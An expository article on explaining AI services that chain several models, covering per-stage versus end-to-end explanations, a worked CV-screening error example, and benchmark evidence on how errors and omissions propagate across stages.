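# Explaining staged AI services that chain several models

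## What a staged AI service is and what explaining its result requires

A staged AI service passes an input through two or more separately trained models in sequence and returns the last model's output. In document processing, one model commonly turns a scanned page into text, another picks out names, dates and amounts, and a third uses them to make a prediction or write a reply. An app that transcribes a visit to the doctor and then summarises the transcript is also a staged service.

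Explainable AI tries to show why a model gave a particular output, and it mostly explains one model at a time. In *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) observe that these methods make individual models clearer while the system around them stays opaque. In a staged service, the last model can only work with what it receives, so an accurate explanation of that model can leave out an earlier model's mistake.

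### The parts of a chain

Each model in the sequence, or each call to a model, is a *stage* with its own input and output, and the whole sequence is a *chain*. A *hand-over*, which many papers call an interface, is the point where one stage's output becomes another stage's input. An *intermediate output*, such as a transcript, a list of fields or a score, is the output of any stage except the last.

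In mathematical terms a chain is a composition of functions. Write x for the original input and f₁ to f₄ for four stages:

z₁ = f₁(x), z₂ = f₂(z₁), z₃ = f₃(z₂), y = f₄(z₃)

or, in one line, y = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))). The z's are the intermediate outputs and y is the final result. In this strict form only f₁ ever receives x.

Many services have a looser structure than a simple chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) lets a stage receive the original input alongside the outputs of several earlier stages, and it distinguishes two functions for each stage. The first describes what the stage computes from the inputs it receives. The second describes how the stage's output depends on the original input, including the effects of all upstream stages. A *per-stage explanation* explains the first function. An *end-to-end explanation* accounts for the final result in terms of the original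 input, and computing one requires access to the whole chain.

The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of choice. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes a common design for optical character recognition (OCR), the task of turning images of text into text, in which a detection model finds the blocks on a page and other models then read each block. From outside, this looks like a single step. A builder who records only the finished transcript has one stage to explain, while one who also keeps the detected blocks has two and can see when a block was missed.

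The terminology in this area is unsettled. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defined a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with multiple interacting components, including search tools and repeated calls to models. According to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), people often use that term interchangeably with "language model pipeline" and "multi-agent system". *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) emphasizes control logic, the code that decides which component gets an input and how to combine the intermediate results. A staged service is a narrower case, in which one model's output becomes another model's input.

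Some staged services are harder to explain than others. In a chain of fixed models, each model has one job, the connections between models never change, and the intermediate outputs have a set form, such as a table of fields or a number. In a chain of language-model calls, the output passed between calls is often free text, and its content depends on the wording of an instruction. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this prompt chaining, in which each call processes the output of the previous one. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies a strict version, in which every call after the first reads only the previous call's output and is told that the original problem is not available. These calls count as stages even if the same model answers all of them, because someone can inspect each call's input and output. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, which follow paths set by a programmer,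 from agents, in which the model directs the next step. Nobody can write down an agent's composition of functions until the run is over.

Chains may also cross company lines. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that depends on a model of candidate quality, which depends on a text-extraction tool, which depends on an OCR tool. When different firms own these parts, the firm at the end generally knows its direct suppliers but may know little about anyone further up the chain. It cannot probe a supplier's model as it would its own. A single service can combine all these features, with an old OCR engine, two language-model calls and a score bought from another company.

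### Why builders chain pretrained models

The most obvious reason is cost, because the user of a pretrained model avoids most of the expense of training one from scratch. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on pretrained models for core functions. Developers used more than one such model in 52.6% of the projects, and in half of the projects a pretrained model interacted with another model. One of the four kinds of interaction the study found, "feature handoff", is the hand-over described above. In the others, one model guides, evaluates or refines another's work. The sample covers popular public code, so it is weak evidence of how common chains are in commercial services. For commercial use, Zaharia and co-authors reported in 2024 that their colleagues at the data company Databricks found multi-step chains in 30% of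 the language-model applications they looked at.

Zaharia and colleagues also give design reasons for combining components. Changing a system is often faster than retraining a model, separate components can bring in fresh data or filter outputs, and builders can match cost and quality to the task. Hopkins and colleagues describe the arrangement as an ordinary division of labour, in which firms specialise and costs fall.

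*Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a service deployed at the Chinese company Alibaba that extracts information from CVs. It combines the text stored in a PDF with OCR of any images, uses a layout model to put the pieces in reading order, and then has a small language model pull out the fields. On 100 real CVs, the chain took 1.54 seconds per document and reached an F1 score of 0.964. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of true items found.) Claude-4, a far larger model, took 22.71 seconds and scored 0.919 when it worked directly on OCR text without the layout step. However, Claude-4 did slightly worse on dates inside the chain than outside it (0.972 against 0.986), and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the layout model sometimes splits the text in the wrong place.

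Giving the page image to a single model that handles both pictures and text would avoid the hand-over. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on business documents at the software company SAP. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 76.8 out of 100 with the image alone and 74.1 with OCR text, but Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.1 with the image and 70.1 with OCR text. Those models are old, and newer ones may well read pages better. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (Schubert and Bießmann, 2026) compared 35 set-ups built from openly available models on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. The best chain and the best single model tied at 0.509, under a rule that counted a course only if every entry in its row matched. Most chains did far worse, and Schubert and Bießmann trace much of the gap to whether the OCR output preserved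 the structure of the tables.

So a single model is a real alternative, and for some documents a better one. But it produces no intermediate transcript to compare with the page, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an explanation. Shen and colleagues also report that the great majority of mature document systems in industry still run OCR and then a separate extraction model.

### A misread CV

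Consider a service that screens job applications. A text-recognition model reads a scanned CV, an extraction model turns the text into fields, a scoring model rates the candidate on those fields, and a language model writes the recommendation that the recruiter sees. The text-recognition model misreads 11 years of experience as 1, and the service rejects the candidate.

| Stage | What it receives | What it produces | Right, given its input? |
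|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Scan showing "11 years" | "1 year" | No |
| Field extraction | Text with "1 year" | Experience: 1 | Yes |
| Scoring | Experience: 1, with the other fields | A low score, with experience as the main factor | Yes |
| Recommendation | The low score and its main factor | "Rejected for little experience" | Yes |

Three of the four stages worked correctly. The case is invented, but errors in dates and durations occur even in good systems. In Zhu and colleagues' test on real CVs, about 2% of the date fields that could be compared with a true entry were wrong. Their service handles at least 240 CVs a minute. If each CV listed only one job and one degree, both with start and end dates, the same error rate would add about 18 wrong dates a minute to the company's records. The 2% figure does not show which part of the chain caused the errors.

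Someone who asks why the service rejected this candidate could be asking any of three things.

*What in the input moved the result?* The usual tool for answering this is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered a model's output. LIME and SHAP are two well-known attribution methods. For the scoring model, an attribution might give experience a large negative number, the candidate's degree a small positive one and languages a number near zero. These numbers apply to the fields, but the input the candidate sent was the scan. Relating the result to the scan requires carrying the attribution back through two more models, using methods that have their own difficulties. If that worked, it would identify the part of the page where the years of experience are printed.

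Even a perfect attribution of the result to parts of the scan doesn't show what each stage passed to the next. A recruiter who looks at the highlighted patch sees "11 years" and can't tell why it would count against anyone. The explanation also needs to include the intermediate output, "1 year", which the later stages used instead.

The table's last three rows can't show whether that was correct, because the figure is 1 at every stage after text recognition. Someone has to compare the transcript with the page or ask the candidate.

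"Rejected for little experience" answers the question about what moved the result, but only as far back as the scoring model's input. It omits the value the chain used and the fact that a model that sometimes drops digits read that value from a picture. A recruiter would naturally take the sentence as a statement about the candidate, but it accurately describes only a field in a database. How much such an error grows depends on the later stages, and here it changed the outcome completely.

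### What a stage can state in its own support

A stage could supply more than its output. Its *stated basis* is what it reports in support of that output, and it has four parts:

- the input it received
- the evidence it used
- how sure it is
- what it lacked

For the text-recognition model, these would be the page image, the part of the page each line of text was read from, a confidence figure for each line, and a note of any problem, such as a fold hiding part of the line. For the scoring model, they would be the fields it received, its feature attribution, a confidence figure, and a note that it had no access to the scan.

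Most of this has a precedent in general principles for explaining AI. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, proposed that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, in a form that its users understand and that accurately reflects the process that produced them. It also proposed that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when sufficiently confident. In a chain, the received input is worth listing separately because most stages receive another model's guess, whereas a single model's input is usually a given.

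The Alibaba service gives an example of stated evidence. For long passages such as job descriptions, the language model returns a range of line numbers instead of retyping the text, and ordinary software then copies those lines out. Another check discards any entry whose employer or job title does not appear in the document's text. Both measures guard against a language model that invents or paraphrases, but neither would catch the misread CV, because the text of a scanned page is itself OCR output and the line number would lead the recruiter to "1 year". To expose the mistake, the evidence has to include the part of the page image that the text was read from. The chain that Zhu and colleagues built keeps the page coordinates of each piece of text, which would make that possible.

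### Faithful and correct

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the output, whether or not the output is right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model's behaviour on a particular input. "The score is low because the experience field is 1" is therefore a faithful explanation of a wrong result. If the service had instead read the CV correctly and rightly recommended the candidate because of her 11 years of experience, but the language model had credited her degree, the explanation would be unfaithful even though the result was right.

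Readers cannot judge this from the wording. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation may fail to capture what influenced the output. The CV service runs this risk because one model computes the score and another writes the reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and calls for a graded one.

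With a chain, one also has to ask whether an explanation is faithful to a single model or to the whole chain. "Little experience" is faithful to the scoring model, but as an explanation of how the chain got from the scan to the rejection, it omits the step that decided the case.

### Who needs which answer

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) noted in an early draft of the NIST principles that different users need different types of explanation. For a staged service, the type each person needs depends largely on what they can do with the answer.

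The recruiter is the user and has to decide whether to act on this one recommendation. Reading every intermediate output would be slow. It is more useful to show the recruiter the few values that most affected the result, a warning where a stage had low confidence, and a quick way to see where on the page each value came from. If "experience: 1 year" appears beside a clipping of the scan, the recruiter can spot the error quickly.

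The builder wants to know which stage fails, how often and on what sort of document. To find out, the builder needs stored intermediate outputs from many runs, including runs that nobody complained about. Zaharia and colleagues advised developers in 2024 to track every step of such a system along with its intermediate outputs. If another firm owns the text-recognition model, the builder may have only the transcript from that stage.

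The candidate has the most at stake but usually gets the least information. Hopkins and colleagues point out that people use explanations to improve their chances next time. A candidate who reads "little experience" will conclude that she should get more, even though she already has 11 years. Whatever the law requires the employer to disclose, it would help her to see the value the service held about her and have a way to dispute it. She is also the only person involved who would immediately know that "1 year" is wrong.

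## How an error in one stage affects the stages after it

In the CV example, one stage made a mistake and the three stages after it carried the mistake through to the end. If every mistake did that, the accuracy of a chain would be easy to calculate. Suppose that four stages are each right 95% of the time and that a mistake in one has no bearing on whether another makes one too. The chain is right only when all four stages are right:

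0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

A service whose stages each fail once in twenty times would therefore fail almost once in five.

In practice, mistakes at different stages are seldom independent. An unusual page layout, for instance, can cause errors in both the text-recognition model and the extraction model. The chain would be right 95% of the time if all four stages failed on the same 5% of CVs, and 80% of the time if no CV caused more than one stage to fail. The 81% figure for independent mistakes is therefore close to the worst case, provided each stage does as well inside the chain as it did when its builder tested it alone.

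That condition often fails. Builders tend to test a stage on correct input, but in the chain it gets whatever the previous stage produced. It may do worse on that input, and then the chain can fall below 80%. It may also reach the right result from a wrong input, which the simple product doesn't allow for, and then the chain does better than predicted.

### A formula with room for rescue

For a chain of two stages, a slightly longer formula covers both possibilities:

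P(correct) = p·q + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the share of cases that the first stage gets right, and q is the second stage's success rate in those cases. The rescue rate, r, is how often the second stage succeeds when the first stage was wrong. The simple product sets r to zero and takes q from a separate test.

*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to fill this in. Its system works on dashboards, which are screens that show many charts. Given a request such as "Find the highest bar in the top-right bar chart", the system draws a box around that bar. A chart finder first picks out the right chart and crops the image to it. A separately trained element finder then looks for the bar inside the crop. A box counts as right if its overlap with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

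On 414 requests outside the training set, the chart finder was right 376 times. The element finder then succeeded in 226 of those 376 cases, and it also succeeded in 14 of the 38 cases where the chart finder had failed:

P(correct) = 0.908 × 0.601 + 0.092 × 0.368 ≈ 0.58

Of the 174 failures, 150 (86%) came after the first stage had found the correct chart. If the other rates stay fixed, one more percentage point of accuracy in the element finder adds p, or 0.91 of a point, to the accuracy of the whole chain. One more point in the chart finder adds only q − r, or 0.23 of a point. In the CV service, by contrast, the later stages rarely err on correct input and rarely recover from wrong input, so q − r is close to 1 and nearly every misreading leads to a wrong result.

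The rescue rate is the least certain of the three numbers. It is based on 38 cases, and it was 9 out of 17 in one part of the data and 5 out of 21 in the other.

### Two working stages and a failed chain

Zhang and colleagues also tested the element finder on correctly cropped charts. Combining that test with the results of the full chain gives eight groups of cases:

| Chart finder | Element finder, given the correct chart | Chain right | Chain wrong |
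|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 210 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 9 |

The 135 failures in the second row are easy to explain because the element finder missed the target even in a perfect crop. The 15 failures in the top row are harder to explain because both stages passed their own tests.

Zhang and colleagues trace these cases to the pass mark for the chart finder. A box that lies entirely inside the correct chart and covers 51% of it passes, although almost half the chart is missing. If the highest bar is in the missing part, the element finder can't find it. They suggest leaving a wider margin around the crop, checking explicitly that it covers the target, or applying a stricter test.

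The pass mark also explains most of the rescues. A box more than twice the size of the chart fails the test, but it may still contain everything the element finder needs. In 12 of the 14 rescued cases, the element finder also succeeded on the correct crop, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faulty crop still included the target. So in these cases the element finder didn't repair the chart finder's error, which had no effect on its task.

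A stage's accuracy score is a poor guide to how well the whole chain works unless it measures what the next stage needs. A text-recognition model can read 99% of the characters on a CV correctly and still misread the one digit the scoring model depends on.

### Oracle runs and cascaded runs

The test on correctly cropped charts is an *oracle run*, in which a stage gets the correct upstream output. A *cascaded run* repeats the test with the upstream stage's actual output. The gap between the two scores is the usual measure of how much upstream errors lower a stage's performance.

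On the dashboards, the element finder succeeded in 252 of 414 cases when given the correct crop (the oracle run) and in 240 when given the chart finder's crop (the cascaded run), a net loss of 12 cases, or about 3 percentage points. The choice of crop changed the outcome in 48 cases, four times the net loss. In 30 of them, the element finder succeeded only with the correct crop, and in the other 18 it succeeded only with the chart finder's crop, so a perfect chart finder would have made those 18 answers wrong. The net figure may be enough for a builder tracking overall quality, but someone disputing a single result needs to compare the two runs for that case.

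The loss from errors passed between stages was small compared with the benefit of having two stages. On the test requests, the element finder located 26.2% of the targets when it searched the whole dashboard, while the full chain located 66.8%.

Chen, Shu and Ren (2026), in *PCFBench*, ran the same comparison on a longer chain. The task is to improve the design of photonic crystal fibres, which guide light through a pattern of tiny structures along their length. One vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, answers four calls in turn:

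- Perception names the family of fibre from a picture of its cross-section.
- Understanding estimates how much light the fibre loses.
- Reasoning identifies the main cause of the loss.
- Design proposes which dimension to change, in which direction and to what value.

In the oracle run, each call receives correct answers to the earlier questions, and in the cascaded run, it receives the model's own answers. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the right dimension to change and the share in which its proposed change met the benchmark's rules for reducing the loss.

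| Model | Right dimension, oracle | Right dimension, cascaded | Successful change, oracle | Successful change, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 32.5% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 58.0% | 47.5% | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Lite | 42.0% | 30.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

All three models lost between 10 and 17 points. That is a lot, given that each call in the chain also receives an original image and could detect an earlier mistake. None is a leading model as of late 2026, so stronger models may lose less.

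Chen and colleagues also publish scores for individual stages, but these are not the p and q of the formula. Understanding is scored by F1 for sorting fibres into classes by their light loss, and reasoning by the share of loss mechanisms named correctly. That table has no score for perception, the first stage. For GPT-4o-mini, understanding fell from 0.620 in the oracle run to 0.480 in the cascaded run, and reasoning fell from 0.545 to 0.395. Those drops are about as large as the ones at the end of the chain. The comparison is loose because the scores measure different things, but it shows no sign that the damage grows from one call to the next.

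The benchmark's end-to-end score also needs careful interpretation because it excludes rescues, in which the model names the wrong family but still chooses the right direction of change. A case counts as a success only if both are right. On this score, GPT-4o-mini fell from 38.0% to 21.5% and Qwen-VL-Max from 44.0% to 29.5%. When perception was wrong, the direction was also wrong in 68.5% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 62.5% for Qwen-VL-Max. The remaining cases were rescues, though some must have been lucky guesses, since the model could only choose increase or decrease.

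Two of GPT-4o-mini's scores are hard to reconcile. In the cascaded run, it chose the right direction in 73.5% of the cases where it had named the family correctly. In the oracle run, where the later calls always receive the correct family, its end-to-end score is only 38.0%. Perhaps the fibres it fails to recognise are also harder to improve, but that effect would have to be very large to explain the difference. The gaps run the same way for all three models, and that pattern is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

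### Can one factor describe how errors spread?

Earlier work tried to summarize the spread of errors in a single number. In *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps, algorithms and hyperparameter choices*, Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019) studied image classifiers that extract features from an image, transform them, and classify the result. They divided the error due to each step into a direct part, α, and a propagated part, γα, where γ is the *propagation factor*.

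They estimated both parts from three differences in the final error:

- ΔE₁ is the extra error from choosing a step's algorithm at random while tuning everything else.
- ΔE₂ is the same extra error when basic benchmark algorithms replace the tuned ones in the later steps.
- ΔE₃ is how much worse those benchmark algorithms do than tuned ones when the step itself also uses a benchmark algorithm.

The model connects them with two equations:

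ΔE₁ = α + γα

ΔE₂ = α + γ(α + ΔE₃)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives γ = (ΔE₂ − ΔE₁) / ΔE₃, and then α = ΔE₁ / (1 + γ). With invented values of 0.12 for ΔE₁, 0.14 for ΔE₂ and 0.10 for ΔE₃, γ is 0.2, the direct error is 0.10 and the propagated error is 0.02.

On four sets of medical and materials-science images, direct error made up most of the total. The derivation assumes that γ stays constant along the pipeline, but the estimated γ shrinks from feature extraction to classification, where it is close to zero. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works, because early steps have more steps after them to affect. That is reasonable, but the decline also means that no single value of γ describes the whole pipeline.

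The model also assumes that propagated error is proportional to direct error, so doubling the direct error doubles the propagated error. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) provides data that can test this assumption, although in different units. Jung and Choi turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech and added noise at seven levels. A speech-recognition model transcribed each question, and four language models answered using the transcript and a correct written passage. In the oracle run, the language models received the original written question.

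The table shows the average of the four models' F1 scores at selected noise levels. A lower decibel (dB) value means more noise. The last column shows the loss in F1 divided by the share of characters the recogniser got wrong.

| Question given to the language models | Characters wrong | Average F1 | F1 lost per unit of character error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 0.800 | n/a |
| Transcript, clean speech | 3.2% | 0.792 | 0.25 |
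| Transcript, +5 dB | 6.9% | 0.774 | 0.39 |
| Transcript, 0 dB | 11.4% | 0.748 | 0.46 |
| Transcript, −5 dB | 25.8% | 0.663 | 0.53 |
| Transcript, −10 dB | 49.8% | 0.538 | 0.53 |

The factor in the last column doubles and then levels off, rather than staying constant. The 0.25 is rough because it depends on a loss of less than one point of F1, but the next rows continue the trend. A likely reason is that a language model can often guess one garbled word from the words around it, but as the noise rises, those words become garbled too.

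Using a better language model gave only limited help. At the worst noise level, each of the four language models kept between 63% and 71% of its own oracle score, and the weakest kept the largest share. Jung and Choi infer that the loss depends mainly on what the recogniser failed to pass on.

### Errors that pass on, grow, disappear or change

These averages mix several different outcomes. An error can pass to the next stage unchanged, as when "1 year" in the transcript becomes "Experience: 1" in the extracted fields. It can also grow, disappear, or turn into a different kind of error.

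A single wrong character in a transcript can change the meaning of a question. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts that each differed from the true question by exactly one character. In one of their examples, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about "the first dynasty". One of the language models scored an F1 of 0.647 on these questions, against 0.819 on the full set in its original wording. The two sets contain different questions, so the wrong character may account for only part of that gap. Korean is especially vulnerable to such errors because one written syllable often carries a whole unit of meaning. Digits are similarly vulnerable in any language, but Jung and Choi left out every question that contained one, so their results don't show how often a wrong digit would have this effect.

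Whether a transcription error affects the next task depends largely on how much that task relies on exact words. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on Persian audio, the quality of a model's transcript made little difference to whether it answered a given multiple-choice reasoning question correctly. Tasks that depended on exact words improved substantially when the model received a correct transcript. Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, does not capture this difference because it counts every inserted, missing or substituted word equally. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, studied how well language models correct such errors and proposed a different score for recognisers whose output goes to a language model.

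Simply warning a model that its input may contain errors doesn't seem to remove their effect. When Jung and Choi added a note that the question came from speech recognition and might contain mistakes, the two larger language models' scores barely changed and the two smaller models' scores fell, one by almost 4 F1 points. The note didn't identify the doubtful word, so the models could do little with it.

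A small gap between the oracle and cascaded runs does not prove that the next stage handled the errors well. *GSLM2* (2026) includes tests in which a language model must tell a correct sentence from a faulty one. Transcripts of the spoken sentences can contain cues unrelated to grammar that make the choice easier, which would hide some of the harm from recognition errors.

An error is hardest to trace from the final result when it changes kind between stages. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, one of which asked what causes ringworm. The speech recogniser confused similar-sounding words, and the question became "Is Samar caused by hunting?" The language model answered "heat", although it answered "fungus" when given the correct text. The recognition error had become a false medical claim, and someone who saw only the answer would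 probably blame the language model's knowledge.

The same study measured the effect of adding a third stage to the chain. The language model, Google's Gemini, scored its own answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

| What the language model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| Telugu transcript, from either of two recognisers | 3.40 or 3.09 |
| Machine translation of the correct text into English | 2.74 |
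| Machine translation of a transcript, four combinations | 2.44 to 2.80 |

Akkiraju and colleagues conclude that errors compound across the stages. Adding translation certainly did harm, but the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The weaker recogniser lowered the score by 0.54 points on its own and translation lowered it by 0.89. Added together, these losses would bring the score down to 2.20, but even the worst combination scored 2.44. This is probably because some questions were lost at both stages, and each could only be counted wrong once. As on the dashboards, the averages also combine gains and losses. Transcripts from the better recogniser lowered the score on 11.9% of questions and raised it on 4.8%.

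These measurements come from speech. A text-recognition model also passes its output to the next stage, but it confuses characters that look alike rather than words that sound alike, so the size of the effect may differ for scanned documents.

One way to avoid transcription errors is to give the audio directly to a model that can process it. In Jung and Choi's test, such a model beat the comparable chain at every noise level, by 0.037 in F1 on clean speech and by 0.112 at the worst noise level. But on clean speech it scored 0.850, while the chain's language model scored 0.819 even when given the correct text, so most of the lead on clean speech must come from something other than avoiding transcription errors.

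*From Sound to Sense* (2026) obtained the opposite ranking. Its task was to find objects in aerial and satellite images from spoken descriptions. A chain with a weak speech recogniser found 53.0% of the objects, and one with a strong recogniser found 80.8%, almost the same as the 81.0% reached with correct text. The best model that worked directly from speech found 72.0%, so a chain can evidently do better than a direct model when its first stage is good enough.

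Direct models can avoid a recogniser's mistakes, but they also make their own. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which a direct model working from noisy speech understood a command that the recogniser had garbled. In another example, the direct model understood the type of request but returned "rock" when the speaker had said "rap", a word that the recogniser got right and the chain passed on correctly.

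## What is lost when one stage hands its output to the next

A chain can also give a wrong result even when every stage has produced something true. Suppose a CV gives parental leave as the reason for a two-year gap between jobs. The extraction model correctly fills in its fields for employers, job titles and dates, but it has no field for the reason behind a gap. The scoring model therefore receives an unexplained gap and lowers the score. The two-stage formula would count this as a success for extraction and a failure for scoring, although the scoring model's input did not include the leave.

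A checker can catch a misread digit by comparing the fields with the page, but that comparison would not reveal the omission here, because every field matches. To find it, the checker would have to look for information on the page that is missing from the fields, and know which of it the scoring model needed.

### Accurate reports that settle nothing

Chu and Shen (2026) give a small example of how information is lost between models in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One language model knows which connector a customer ordered, and another knows which connector the warehouse sent. There are two types, equally likely. If each model has to give the probability that the order was filled correctly, the right answer is 50% whichever connector it has seen. Both reports are accurate, but together they don't help determine whether the order was filled correctly, while the names of the two connectors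 would have settled it.

Chu and Shen measure the loss as a difference between two uncertainties:

Δ = H(Y | reports) − H(Y | all the evidence)

H(Y | …) is the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains once someone has the information after the bar. With the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains after the reports and none after the full evidence, so Δ is one bit, which is all the information in the answer.

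In a further test of 60 orders, the product's capacity and temperature also had to fit. Combining the models' probabilities gave the right answer for 44 orders, while forwarding the specifications gave the right answer for all 60. In a different task, where three sensors gave independent readings of the same machine, the probabilities were enough. Whether a summary such as a probability is good enough therefore depends on the decision it will be used to make.

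Information theory puts a general limit on what a hand-over can preserve. Let C be everything an earlier stage had, M the message it wrote from C, and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is how much C reveals about Y. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this result, the data processing inequality, to argue that one model with the full context can do at least as well as several models that pass messages. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument holds in practice only if both set-ups do the same total amount of reasoning and the single model doesn't get worse as its context grows. The inequality gives no figure for the loss at a particular hand-over, which may be zero.

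Passing everything on is not always enough either. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries and had to look one up. It was right in 22 of 25 cases, and it needed eight times the reasoning allowance to get all 25. When the table's holder received a request for a specific entry, it could send that entry alone, and the answer was right every time. Most staged services run in one direction, though, so an early stage gets no such request, and its builder has to guess what the later stages will need.

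### The decomposition tax

*The Decomposition Tax* measures what is lost at these hand-overs in chains of language-model calls. It tests 21 models with public weights, from nine organisations and with between 1 and 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. GSM-Hard consists of school word problems with awkward numbers, and MATH-500 is drawn from competitions. In the main chain of four calls, the first lists the quantities and the question, a later one turns the list into arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

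In the *strict arm* of the experiment, each call after the first sees only the previous call's output. In the *full arm*, each call also sees the original problem. The model, the calls, their instructions and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

The table shows MATH-500 results for the model with the largest tax in the main tests and for the three newest models in the study. The last column shows results for a single call that reads the problem and answers it.

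| Model | Strict arm | Full arm | Tax | One call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 points | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 points | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 points | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 points | 71.0% |

So gemma-3-12B could solve about four in five of these problems, but the strict chain solved fewer than one in six. The study's counts for the four-call chain cover 20 of the 21 models, excluding OLMo-2-13B, which ran with a lower limit on output length because its context window is short. The tax was clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 on GSM-Hard.

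The full arm gives the model more to read, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, a placebo on GSM-Hard gave the later calls the problem with at most one word left and the rest replaced by blanks, which kept at least 60% of the extra tokens. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested, so the extra length did not help without the words. The study ran no placebo on MATH-500, and it never gave the strict arm the same number of tokens to use on something else, such as a second attempt.

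Showing half of the words also recovered almost none of the tax, and showing three quarters recovered only 15% to 40% of it. That makes sense for a mathematics problem, where one missing condition can make the rest unusable.

The tax includes more than omissions. Nobody planted mistakes in the early calls, but the models surely made some, and a later call that receives the problem may correct them. The strict arm also withholds every output before the most recent one, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of withholding the problem. The clearest evidence about omissions comes from changing what one call must pass on.

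### What the instruction tells a stage to keep

The study compares instructions to give the numbers and the question (*condensing*) with instructions to restate the problem or keep the relationships between its quantities (*preserving*). Across the main tests, the tax averaged 15.2 points when the first call had condensing instructions and 3.9 points when it had preserving ones.

Those chains differed in other ways too. A cleaner test kept a three-call chain fixed and changed only two things about one call's instruction, namely what to keep and whether to write prose or a list. The figures are gemma-3-12B's tax on MATH-500:

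| Instruction | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the quantities, the question and the relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Keep the quantities and the question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

In the list column, the two instructions differ only by the added words "every relationship stated between them". Adding them cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. The tax fell for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

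Suppose Ann has 30 marbles and Ben has 12 more than Ann. A list of quantities might read "30 marbles, 12 marbles, how many does Ben have?" The numbers and the question are correct, but the list omits the words "more than", so the next call could reasonably add, subtract or answer 12.

The 36.5-point figure may overstate the general effect, because a request for "numerical quantities" is a poor fit for some competition problems. When the study reworded the three-call chain without mathematical terms, the loss from the condensing list shrank by between 11.5 and 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had one. In a four-call chain, the loss remained on four of five models after the same kind of rewording, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

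Free text can subtly lose expressions of uncertainty when models rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite texts, including chest X-ray reports, and found that words such as "may" and "suggest" gradually gave way to more certain ones. The rewritten reports still scored high on similarity to the originals. A check that only tests whether two texts are about the same thing would therefore pass a report in which a possible finding had become a definite one.

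### Where to show the problem again

If only one later stage can see the original problem, it can be better to choose the stage that solves it than an earlier one, even though everything afterwards depends on the earlier stage. *The Decomposition Tax* tested this in a chain where the first call restated the problem fully, the second condensed it and the third had to solve it. On gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the third call raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly all of the 25.0 gained by showing it to every call, while showing it only to the second lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

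Showing the original problem to the third call worked better than showing it to the second, for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, showing it to the second call gave worse results than no repair for all seven models, but on GSM-Hard this happened for only three. This is probably because the second call already had a full restatement of the problem and was still instructed to write a condensed list, so anything it learned from the original was lost at the same hand-over.

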